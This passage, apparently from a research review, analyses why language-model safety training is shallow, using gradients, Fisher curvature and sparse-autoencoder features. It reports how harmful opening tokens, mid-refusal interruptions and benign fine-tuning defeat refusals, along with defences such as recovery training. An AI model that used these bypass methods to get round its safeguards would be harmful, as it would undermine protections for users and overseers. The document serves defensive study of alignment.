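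Suppose a three-token answer begins with "Sure" with probability 0.3 and "Sorry" with probability 0.7, and this first word alone decides whether the answer is harmful. The expected harm starts at 0.3. Let θ be the logit of "Sure", the score that the model converts into a probability.

| First word | Probability | Expected harm afterwards | Change in expected harm | Score function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
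| "Sure" | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The gradient from the first position is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.21. This equals 0.3 × 0.7, the slope of the probability of "Sure" with respect to its logit. A training step lowers this logit, which makes "Sure" less likely. The second and third words do not change the expected harm, so their positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

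Young also shows that positions with little influence on harm have only a small gradient. The average of Δₜ² measures the influence of position t, and the gradient from that position is at most proportional to the square root of that average.

### How far the theorem applies

An exact harm horizon is a strong assumption. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so an exact horizon exists only if the harm score does not depend on anything after it. An answer that began with "Sorry" and then gave dangerous instructions would then have to count as harmless.

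Deeper safety is useful because a model that begins a harmful answer can still reduce the harm by recovering later. If the first word decided how harmful an answer was, as the assumption says, recovery would make no difference. The explanation for real models therefore has to rest on the weaker result that later tokens affect harm but contribute little gradient.

Suppose we change the example so that after "Sure" the model continues harmfully with probability 0.9 and turns to a refusal with probability 0.1. The gradient for the logit of "Sure" is now 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.189. For the logit of continuing harmfully it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027, seven times smaller, because the second choice matters only when the model has said "Sure". Once training has lowered the probability of "Sure" to 0.01, the second gradient is only 0.0009. If someone then supplied the "Sure", the model would still continue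 harmfully about 90% of the time.

Qi, Panda and colleagues had described this problem in words. RLHF scores answers the model wrote itself, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what it would do after a harmful opening.

Young's main analysis treats the parameters for each position as separate, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In an appendix, Young shows that when weights are shared, training on early tokens can change later predictions as a side effect. Young predicts that chat models will differ from base models late in an answer but will be no more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Young ran no experiments to test this prediction.

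The result also depends on the reward. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 rewards safe partial answers, and a partial answer can become harmful in any sentence. If the reward reflects this, Young's formula gives later tokens a gradient too.

### Training on written refusals

The theorem covers training that rewards the model's own answers. In supervised fine-tuning on written refusals, by contrast, every token of the refusal has its own loss, so the gradient beyond a horizon can be zero only if the model already predicts those tokens perfectly.

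Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the base model tends to continue a text in the way it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. This makes the later words of a refusal predictable once the first words are in place. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's logit is −0.98 (the probability minus 1). If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so training mostly changes the opening.

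Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that each later token has a probability above 1 − ε for some small ε. The probabilities measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, but remained much lower than the proof assumes. Lyu and colleagues consider values around 0.5 already high for open-ended text, and they claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption.

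With an average probability of 0.5, the average slope is −0.5, about half the largest possible size. Their limit on the gradient from one late token is proportional to √(2ε)/(1 − ε), which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01 but 2 for ε = 0.5. The actual factor never exceeds √2, so at ε = 0.5 the limit adds no constraint. There are also far more late tokens than early ones. One of the Llama-2 refusals that Qi, Panda and colleagues quote has 325 tokens, and even modest gradients from the last 320 could add up to more than those from the first five, unless they largely cancel.

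A simpler explanation, which does not require small gradients, is that the training data contains no examples of what to do after a harmful opening. Every late token in a written refusal follows a refusal opening, so training on it only teaches the model how to continue refusing. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write examples that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse.

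Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, partly fills this gap because its training pairs include harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues extend their argument to DPO because the base model also predicts the later tokens of a harmful answer well.

There is some evidence that DPO also affects tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after DPO in stages. However, making a particular harmful sentence less likely does not necessarily teach a model to refuse halfway through an answer.

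### Is there direct evidence of concentrated gradients?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to gradients that weaken later in the answer. They define the size of the gradient from each position's loss, but they report differences between models' predictions rather than gradients. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. This confirms the earlier pattern in a newer model but doesn't show that weak gradients caused it. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured gradients by position, but they did so while fine-tuning a model that had already had safety training.

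Bach and colleagues argue that safety training changes mainly the first words of an answer partly because later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which dilute their gradients. This is doubtful for a transformer, where the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. They also argue, more plausibly, that activations at early positions affect many later predictions and so receive gradients from the losses on those predictions.

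They also count "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, and interpret them as signs of incomplete safety training. In harmful contexts they find about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary contexts. But any token that safety training made less likely is base-favoured by definition, so a high count may simply mean that training changed a lot. If the tokens marked incomplete training, there should be more of them late in the answer, but there are fewer. The comparison also uses a base model from Llama 3.1 and a chat model from Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the model version.

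In a more informative experiment, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates whatever the chat model's training had changed. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the share of harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability changed by less than two percentage points. The chat model's predictions after a harmful opening must therefore contain some useful safety information, though too weak to control the answer by itself. The opening was short, so the experiment does not show whether this still holds hundreds of tokens later.

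### Training models to recover

The most direct remedy is to add the missing examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal, and half the time the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests, with the model's own original answers, to preserve its other behaviour. The table gives the share of harmful answers after harmful openings of different lengths:

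| Length of harmful opening | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. General usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Recovery training helped less against requests containing strings of tokens designed to defeat refusal, which still succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 36.5% before.

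The protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original model. Recovery training did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, where the refusal rate was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the original.

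Harmful text can also appear in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues let Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B begin a refusal, then interrupted it with a short harmful passage. Both models continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. They conclude that protecting the opening, or a longer stretch after it, is not enough, and propose training the model to return to its refusal after an interruption. For each example, they try 32 places for the harmful passage and train on the one where the model is most likely to continue it.

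They compared three kinds of further training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These are the attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

| Training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst interruption | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

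Each method works best on the situation it trains for, and the improvement only partly carries over to the other. On Gemma-2-9B, attacks using harmful openings succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time after training on interruptions, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after training on harmful openings. The study counted any continuation without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so some of the answers it counted may have been harmless or meaningless. It did not report over-refusal.

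Bach and colleagues instead trained models to give low scores to the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most in harmful contexts. After harmful openings, the share of harmful answers fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. General ability hardly changed, though none of the tests covered over-refusal. On Llama-2, recovery training reduced the share almost as much, to 0.8%. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that base-favoured tokens became more frequent after the remedy. That fits the view that these tokens show how much training has changed the model rather than where training is incomplete.

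Young's analysis suggests how far a model's predictions must move from the base model's for it to recover after harmful text. Young adds a penalty at every position where the model, given harmful text up to that point, fails to produce a recovery token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to a penalty of strength β is to raise the log-odds of recovery, log[p/(1 − p)], by exactly β. If the base model would recover with probability 0.01, raising this to 0.5 takes a β of 4.6 and moves the predictions away from the base model by a KL divergence of 1.6. If the original probability is one in a million, reaching 0.5 takes a β of 13.8 and the divergence is 6.2.

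If a longer harmful text makes the base model less likely to turn back, recovering later in a harmful answer requires a larger departure from the base model. Young warns that with larger departures the model may lose some fluency or knowledge. Breaking off partway can also be worse than finishing the answer with suitable context.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues get a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer without retraining it. At regular intervals as the model writes, their software inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn and checks whether the model then begins a refusal. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with less than 25% after only 100 tokens without it. A second version applies a simple classifier to the activations at the inserted markers. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless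 answers with over 99.5% accuracy in validation and worked on harmful texts of up to 2,500 tokens.

Information about harm is therefore still available deep into an answer, even when the model does not act on it. Safety training seems to connect detecting harm with refusing mainly at the point where an answer normally begins.

### Models that reason before answering

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first words of the answer may come after thousands of other tokens. If training rewards the final answer, Young's formula still applies, because the formula is the same for reasoning tokens as for any others. If the reasoning determines whether the model will refuse, the gradient falls on the reasoning tokens. If the first words of the answer can still change that decision, they receive a gradient too.

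In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then applied it at each token of the reasoning in several models. In models that often answered harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

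Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse but suppress the intention at the end. However, the classifier's examples of refusals all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful content rather than an intention to refuse. The high scores would then show only that the model recognises harm while it reasons. The drop in scores still matters for behaviour, since disabling a small set of attention heads that contributed to it brought the share of harmful answers below 10%.

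Repairing these models took little data. From a set of 40,000 training examples, Yin and colleagues selected the 700 with the largest drops. Training on those 700 lowered the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 32.0% to 5.0%, and training on the full set lowered it to 2.5%. Accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 42.7% to 41.7% with the 700 examples and to 40.7% with the full set. The models could apparently already do most of what refusing requires, much as base models can continue a refusal.

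Reasoning does not by itself protect a model from harmful openings. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which reason before answering, refused nearly all direct harmful requests but fewer than 10% after 25 tokens of harmful text. Bach and colleagues gave Qwen-3-8B 384 harmful requests with harmful openings. The model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 responses, but 136 of those were harmful, often because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After Bach and colleagues trained the model, it reasoned explicitly about safety in 231 responses, of which 196 were safe.

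These results suggest that the start of the answer remains a weak point in reasoning models, but they do not show that safety training mainly changes the start. Yin and colleagues compared different finished models, and the position-by-position comparisons with base models used chat models that answer without reasoning first. Researchers could test this by comparing one reasoning model before and after safety training at every position, from the first token of its reasoning to the end of its answer.

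## Can gradients explain why later fine-tuning weakens refusal?

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it refuse far fewer harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. It rose from 0% to 59.6% in a copy that had first received extra training on about 10,000 refusals.

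The models' other abilities declined too. The first model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. The damage also depends on the kind of training. When training changed only small add-on matrices (LoRA), the first model's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

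One possible explanation is that the gradients conflict, so training a model to give helpful answers also trains it away from refusing, as in the toy model. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient from harmful training data, then trained a model on the 100 least similar. Its attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a model trained on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. Avoiding conflict at the start of training reduced the damage, but most of it remained.

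### Fisher information and curvature

Some researchers look for the rest of the explanation in curvature, the rate at which a slope changes. Suppose we measure the loss of safety as the KL divergence between the aligned model's predictions on harmful requests and those of the fine-tuned model. This divergence is zero before fine-tuning and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the slope there is zero in every direction. A first-order estimate would therefore show no damage from any update, and estimating the damage requires the second-order term, which depends on curvature.

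That term contains the Fisher information matrix, F:

F = average of g gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, and the average runs over harmful requests and the answers the aligned model would give to them. For a small change Δθ in the parameters,

KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is vᵀFv, which equals the average of (g · v)². A step of size a in that direction has an effect of about half the curvature times a². If the curvature is 100, a step of 0.1 has an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the curvature is 0.01, the same step has an effect of 0.00005, which is 10,000 times smaller.

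In the toy model with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, a harmful request gives a curvature of 0.98 along the direction (2, 1) and zero along (1, −2). Lowering w₁ by 0.2 and w₂ by 0.1 reduces the refusal probability from 0.731 to 0.622. The formula gives a divergence of 0.025, and the exact value is 0.026. Lowering w₁ by 0.1 and raising w₂ by 0.2 is a step of the same length, but it produces no divergence because the two changes have opposite effects on the refusal probability and cancel.

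The KL divergence is an imperfect measure of safety because it also rises when a model starts to refuse more. The zero slope at the starting point also comes from using this measure. The probability of refusing has a nonzero slope there, although saturation can make it tiny.

### How a harmless update could bend

Ordinary fine-tuning often damages a model's safety, but *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with a reason to expect random updates to be almost harmless. If d of a model's n parameter directions matter for safety, on average only d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 such directions out of eight billion, that is about one part in eight million.

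Their explanation assumes that the aligned model already behaves ideally on the safety data, so that any departure counts as damage. (An appendix relaxes this.) It then needs three conditions:

- Nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in a few directions.
- The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path of training towards them.

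The third condition does most of the work. If training takes very small steps, the parameters after a training time t have moved by about

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

where g is now the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. H is the Hessian of that loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if g has no component along a sensitive direction, Hg can have one.

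An example with two parameters, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can raise the safety loss even when it starts at right angles to the sensitive direction. The safety loss is 50y², which has a curvature of 100 along y and none along x. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. Its gradient at x = y = 0 is (−1, 0), so training first moves along x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training moves along y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 50 × (t²/2)² = 12.5t⁴.

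| Training time t | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Springer and colleagues derive that, in the general case, the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so each doubling of the time multiplies the loss by 16. They argue that this explains why refusal can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

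The general proof has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by its curvature and allows for an error proportional to t³. For small t, this error can be much larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴), so it could cancel the t⁴ growth.

The gap matters because the conclusion can fail even when all three conditions hold. Suppose the safety loss is 50(y − x²/2)² instead. Its curvature at the start is the same as before, but the safe points now lie along a curve that training follows closely. At t = 0.4 the safety loss is about 0.0005 instead of 0.32. Springer and colleagues extend the theorem to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but they require the rotation to be weak compared with the bending, and the same error term remains. Damage is possible under their conditions, but not "structurally inevitable" as they claim.

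Their experiments mostly test other parts of the theory. They estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions held most of the curvature. But 100 gradients can produce curvature in at most 100 directions, whatever the text, so some concentration was guaranteed. They report no comparison with ordinary answers.

They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from the resulting weight changes. A judge model rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. In full fine-tuning, explicitly harmful data and sets of bad medical or financial advice had clearly higher overlap scores than ordinary data and produced more harmful models. The score failed to identify a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for the damage they do, even though training on them raised the harmfulness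 of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

The score is calculated from the finished weight change, so it can't predict damage before training. It also grows with the size of the update, so it may partly measure how much the model changed. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bending or the growth over time, the theory's most distinctive predictions. LoRA training on school mathematics or dialogue summaries also did no visible damage to the Llama model, whose harmfulness afterwards was 1.10, no higher than before.

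### Is an aligned model sharp or flat?

Guo and colleagues compared the curvature before and after fine-tuning. They took 100 harmful requests with written refusals, computed the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability, and averaged g gᵀ separately for each weight matrix. This average is called the empirical Fisher because it uses fixed answers rather than ones the model would give. Sharpness is the curvature along the steepest direction.

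In the model without extra safety training, the steepest direction accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. This is stronger support for the theory's first condition than the test by Springer and colleagues, though part of the gap may be because refusals are more alike than science answers are.

The extra safety training lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the second MLP matrix of the last layer. In a copy trained on science questions, the corresponding rise was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a late pathway that turns recognized harm into a refusal.

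The flattening is hard to reconcile with the theory that sharp curvature causes fragility. A flat model should tolerate small changes, but this one lost most of its refusals after 100 examples. However, much of the flattening could come from how it was measured. The 100 requests came from the dataset used for the extra safety training, so the model had probably already learned these refusals. Well-learned answers have gradients close to zero, and the empirical Fisher squares those gradients. In the toy model, raising w₁ from 1 to 3 lowers the empirical curvature for w₁ about 1,600-fold, while the true Fisher value falls only about 30-fold.

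By the same reasoning, the sharpness could rise again because the fine-tuned model assigns refusals a lower probability. The rise would then be a result of the weakened refusal, not its cause. The lower probability alone would not explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the margin between refusing and complying, but like the late-layer exchanges described earlier, this does not show where the damage arose. More usefully, they found that the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the scores of compliant words rose higher.

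They also tried a training method that favours flat regions of the fine-tuning loss. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the method reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 42.1% for the Llama model with extra safety training, and from 67.5% to 24.5% for the corresponding Qwen model. Both models also kept more of their general knowledge, so the method may work partly by changing the model less. Because it flattens the fine-tuning loss rather than the safety loss, it is only an indirect test of the curvature explanation.

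Refusal was easy to restore after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did the same in models trained on 5,000. Like the recoveries from a single refusal described earlier, this suggests that much of what the models need to refuse had survived. However, after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama models scored only 28% to 31% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The LoRA versions provide better evidence, because they still scored 63% to 65% and lost none of that during the repair. Guo and colleagues did not report whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

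Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's safety in place. They shifted the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions and compared how the loss curved before and after fine-tuning. The curvature pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. However, two directions are a very small sample, and the loss on harmful text does not directly measure refusal.

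They then used curvature to repair models. Their update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on harmful text)

where H is now an estimate of curvature that comes mainly from ordinary data. The update makes harmful text less likely while taking small steps wherever ordinary performance is sensitive. If two directions have equal gradients but ordinary curvatures of 100 and 1, the step along the second is 100 times larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best of the other defences they tested.

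### Training examples with large gradients

Individual training examples can also differ in how much damage they do. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each example's gradient in the aligned model, using Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. They then trained models on different selections of 3,000 examples:

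| Examples selected | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama: KL from pretrained model | Llama: KL from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left the model further from its aligned version and closer to its pretrained one. Bach and colleagues connect this with earlier work suggesting that aligned models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour. A large gradient means the target answer is far from what the aligned model would write, so learning it may undo some of the safety training.

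Answer length could also explain the result. Answers with large gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Many belonged to tasks such as classification, where the target is a word or two but an aligned model would write more. Training on short answers might teach a model to respond directly instead of explaining why it can't help. Selecting examples by answer length alone would help separate the two explanations.

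Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point from the aligned model towards the pretrained one. In the last value matrix of a Qwen model, the average similarity to that direction was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. The difference is small, and the positive sign is a problem because training moves against the gradient. As the study defines the vectors, a positive similarity means a step away from the pretrained model.

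The practical results are stronger. Bach and colleagues built a training method that discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, then keeps those whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. They trained three models on four tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rates over the four stages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
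| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Random selection is the fairest comparison because it also reduces the amount of training data. Compared with random selection, selecting examples with medium gradients cut attack success by roughly half or more, with similar or better average task scores. Selecting those with small gradients protected refusal even better but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Computing the gradients added 51% to the compute needed for training.

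Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to penalize changes to important weights. It was designed to preserve skills from earlier tasks, so its weak result on Llama doesn't show that a Fisher penalty computed on refusals would fail.

Gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits the length of each batch's gradient, helped much less (31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B). This is probably because the examples with the largest gradients still dominate the direction of a clipped step, whereas selection removes those examples before the step is computed.

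### Training or freezing the high-scoring weights

If importance scores identify the weights that matter for safety, they should be useful during training. Qi and colleagues tested this in two ways with their Expected Safety Impact scores.

The first experiment trained only the top-scoring 1% of weights in base models, using 100 steps on safe answers. On HarmBench, this lowered the attack success rate of Llama3-8B from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it only to 32.7%, and LoRA lowered it to 18.4%. High scores evidently mark weights where training can quickly make a model safer, as steep gradients should. The result doesn't show which weights an already aligned model uses to refuse, since these base models had no explicit safety training.

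The second test is more relevant to harmless fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained three aligned models for 1,000 steps on news classification, medical questions or school mathematics, changing only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights. These are the increases in attack success, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of model and task:

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
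| Lowest-scoring 10% | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of safety within 1%, which is about right for HarmBench but too low for the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The models learned their new tasks as well with the lowest-scoring weights as with random ones, so the protection did not come from learning less. Llama3-8B, for example, reached 78.0% and 77.8% respectively on school mathematics.

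One likely reason for this success is that Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights. A set that large can include most of the weights that other harmful requests would have picked out, even though different sets of requests pick out only partly overlapping safety regions. The choice of weights still matters, because freezing a random 90% gave little protection. The result doesn't show that freezing only the top 1% would be enough, and Wei and colleagues saw no benefit from freezing high-scoring weights in the test described earlier.

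Springer and colleagues warn that any protection fixed at the start of training can fail as the sensitive directions change. The two-parameter examples show when this warning applies. If the safety loss is 50y², freezing y at zero prevents all damage, because training can no longer move in the sensitive direction. If the safety loss is 50(y − x²/2)², freezing y at zero causes damage that unrestricted training would have largely avoided. When x reaches 0.4, the safety loss is 0.32 with y frozen and about 0.0005 without the freeze.

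How well freezing a fixed set of weights works therefore depends on how much the sensitive directions rotate during training. The small losses Qi and colleagues found suggest rotation was not a serious problem over 1,000 steps on three narrow tasks. Recomputing the scores during longer training would test this directly. The content of the data also matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that freezing the layers where refusal seemed to be located failed on six models when the training data was harmful, but could help when a few harmful examples had been included by accident.

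## Can gradients show what in a request makes the model refuse?

The parameter gradients in the previous sections mostly describe how a model behaves across many requests. To study its response to one request, researchers can keep the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to the activations that the request produces. These gradients can reveal concepts that make a model more likely to refuse, but they are much less reliable for identifying the words responsible.

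### The refusal gradient

A method from 2025 uses the refusal direction to measure refusal. Pushing activations along this direction can make a model refuse, so their component along it is a reasonable stand-in:

R = h · r

Here r is the refusal direction, and h is the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token before the answer. Backpropagation gives the gradient of R with respect to the layer 5 activations at every token of the request. This refusal gradient points in the direction in which a small change to those activations raises R fastest.

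The refusal gradient is only a list of numbers for each token. To interpret it, the researchers compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation x by a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector, fᵢ is the strength of feature i at this token (usually zero), and b is a constant. A feature's name, such as "infectious disease", is based on the texts where the feature is most active. A language model often writes these names, and they can be wrong. The method scores each feature by the dot product of dᵢ with the refusal gradient, summed over the tokens of the request.

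This score leaves out fᵢ, the feature's current strength. Suppose feature A has a slope of 0.5 and a strength of 0, while feature B has a slope of 0.1 and a strength of 8. The method ranks A first. Multiplying slope by strength, as SNIP does for weights, gives 0 for A and 0.8 for B, which ranks B first. A would raise R more per unit if it switched on, but only B is contributing now. The refusal gradient can therefore give high scores to concepts that don't affect the model's current response.

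That suits the original test, because the model, Gemma-2-2B, answered all three requests. The requests were for a strategy for hugging a person, a way to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service. The top features included sexual content for the first request, infectious disease for the second and scams for the third. For the hugging request, the features with the most negative scores included greetings and farewells.

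The researchers checked these features by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations at every token of the request. Steering with the infectious disease feature made the model refuse the laboratory request on the grounds that the work might create a dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on R. The tested features can therefore cause a refusal, but steering typically set a feature to about the highest strength it reaches on any text, at every token. With such a strong intervention, it is not surprising that the refusal mentioned pathogens.

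Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that the evidence comes from three hand-selected prompts. The method's developers also called the prompts cherry-picked. They wrote them to be near the border between answering and refusing, and thought the features would be hard to interpret for other requests. The test shows what could make a model refuse a borderline request, but not why models refuse clearly harmful ones.

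### Are harm and refusal separate?

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied requests that chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse. In each layer, they shortlisted the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the model's choice between "I", which usually begins a refusal, and the first token of a compliant answer.

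To check the estimates, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the top-ranked features and counted harmful answers to 300 requests. Features chosen using both the shortlist and the gradient controlled refusal more reliably than features chosen using either alone. Those chosen by gradient alone were often irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to the gradient's dependence on a single output token.

They next ran the search separately on seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every category, and the team called these refusal features. They called the remaining ones harm features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features and made the model less likely to begin with "I":

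| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of "I" after suppressing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in the probability of "I" after suppressing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This supports the idea that detecting harm triggers refusal. The random control contained 100 times as many features, but it is weaker than that suggests because most of them were probably already inactive. Active features unrelated to harm would be a better control.

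The labels also depend partly on how they were defined. A feature that responds to every kind of harm would appear in all seven categories and count as a refusal feature. The harm features, in turn, all came from a shortlist of features aligned with the refusal direction.

Disguised requests provide better evidence that harm and refusal features are separate. Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests that the models refused when their purpose was plain but answered when the wording hid it. In Llama, the disguised wording lowered the activation of the refusal features by 40% but of the harm features by only 10%. The difference was smaller in Gemma, where the activations fell by 73% and 49%.

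They also trained a classifier on Llama's full activations to tell plainly harmful requests from harmless ones. It labelled 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, although Llama had answered them all. Llama's activations therefore contained information about harm that didn't lead to a refusal. In Gemma, the figure was only 48%, so the disguise seems to have hidden the harm itself in about half the cases.

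### Changing one token at a time

Kumar and Ahuja criticize both methods for averaging gradients over tokens, because gradients with opposite signs can cancel out, making an influential feature look irrelevant. They also object that both methods choose all their features at once, even though changing one feature can change the gradients for the others.

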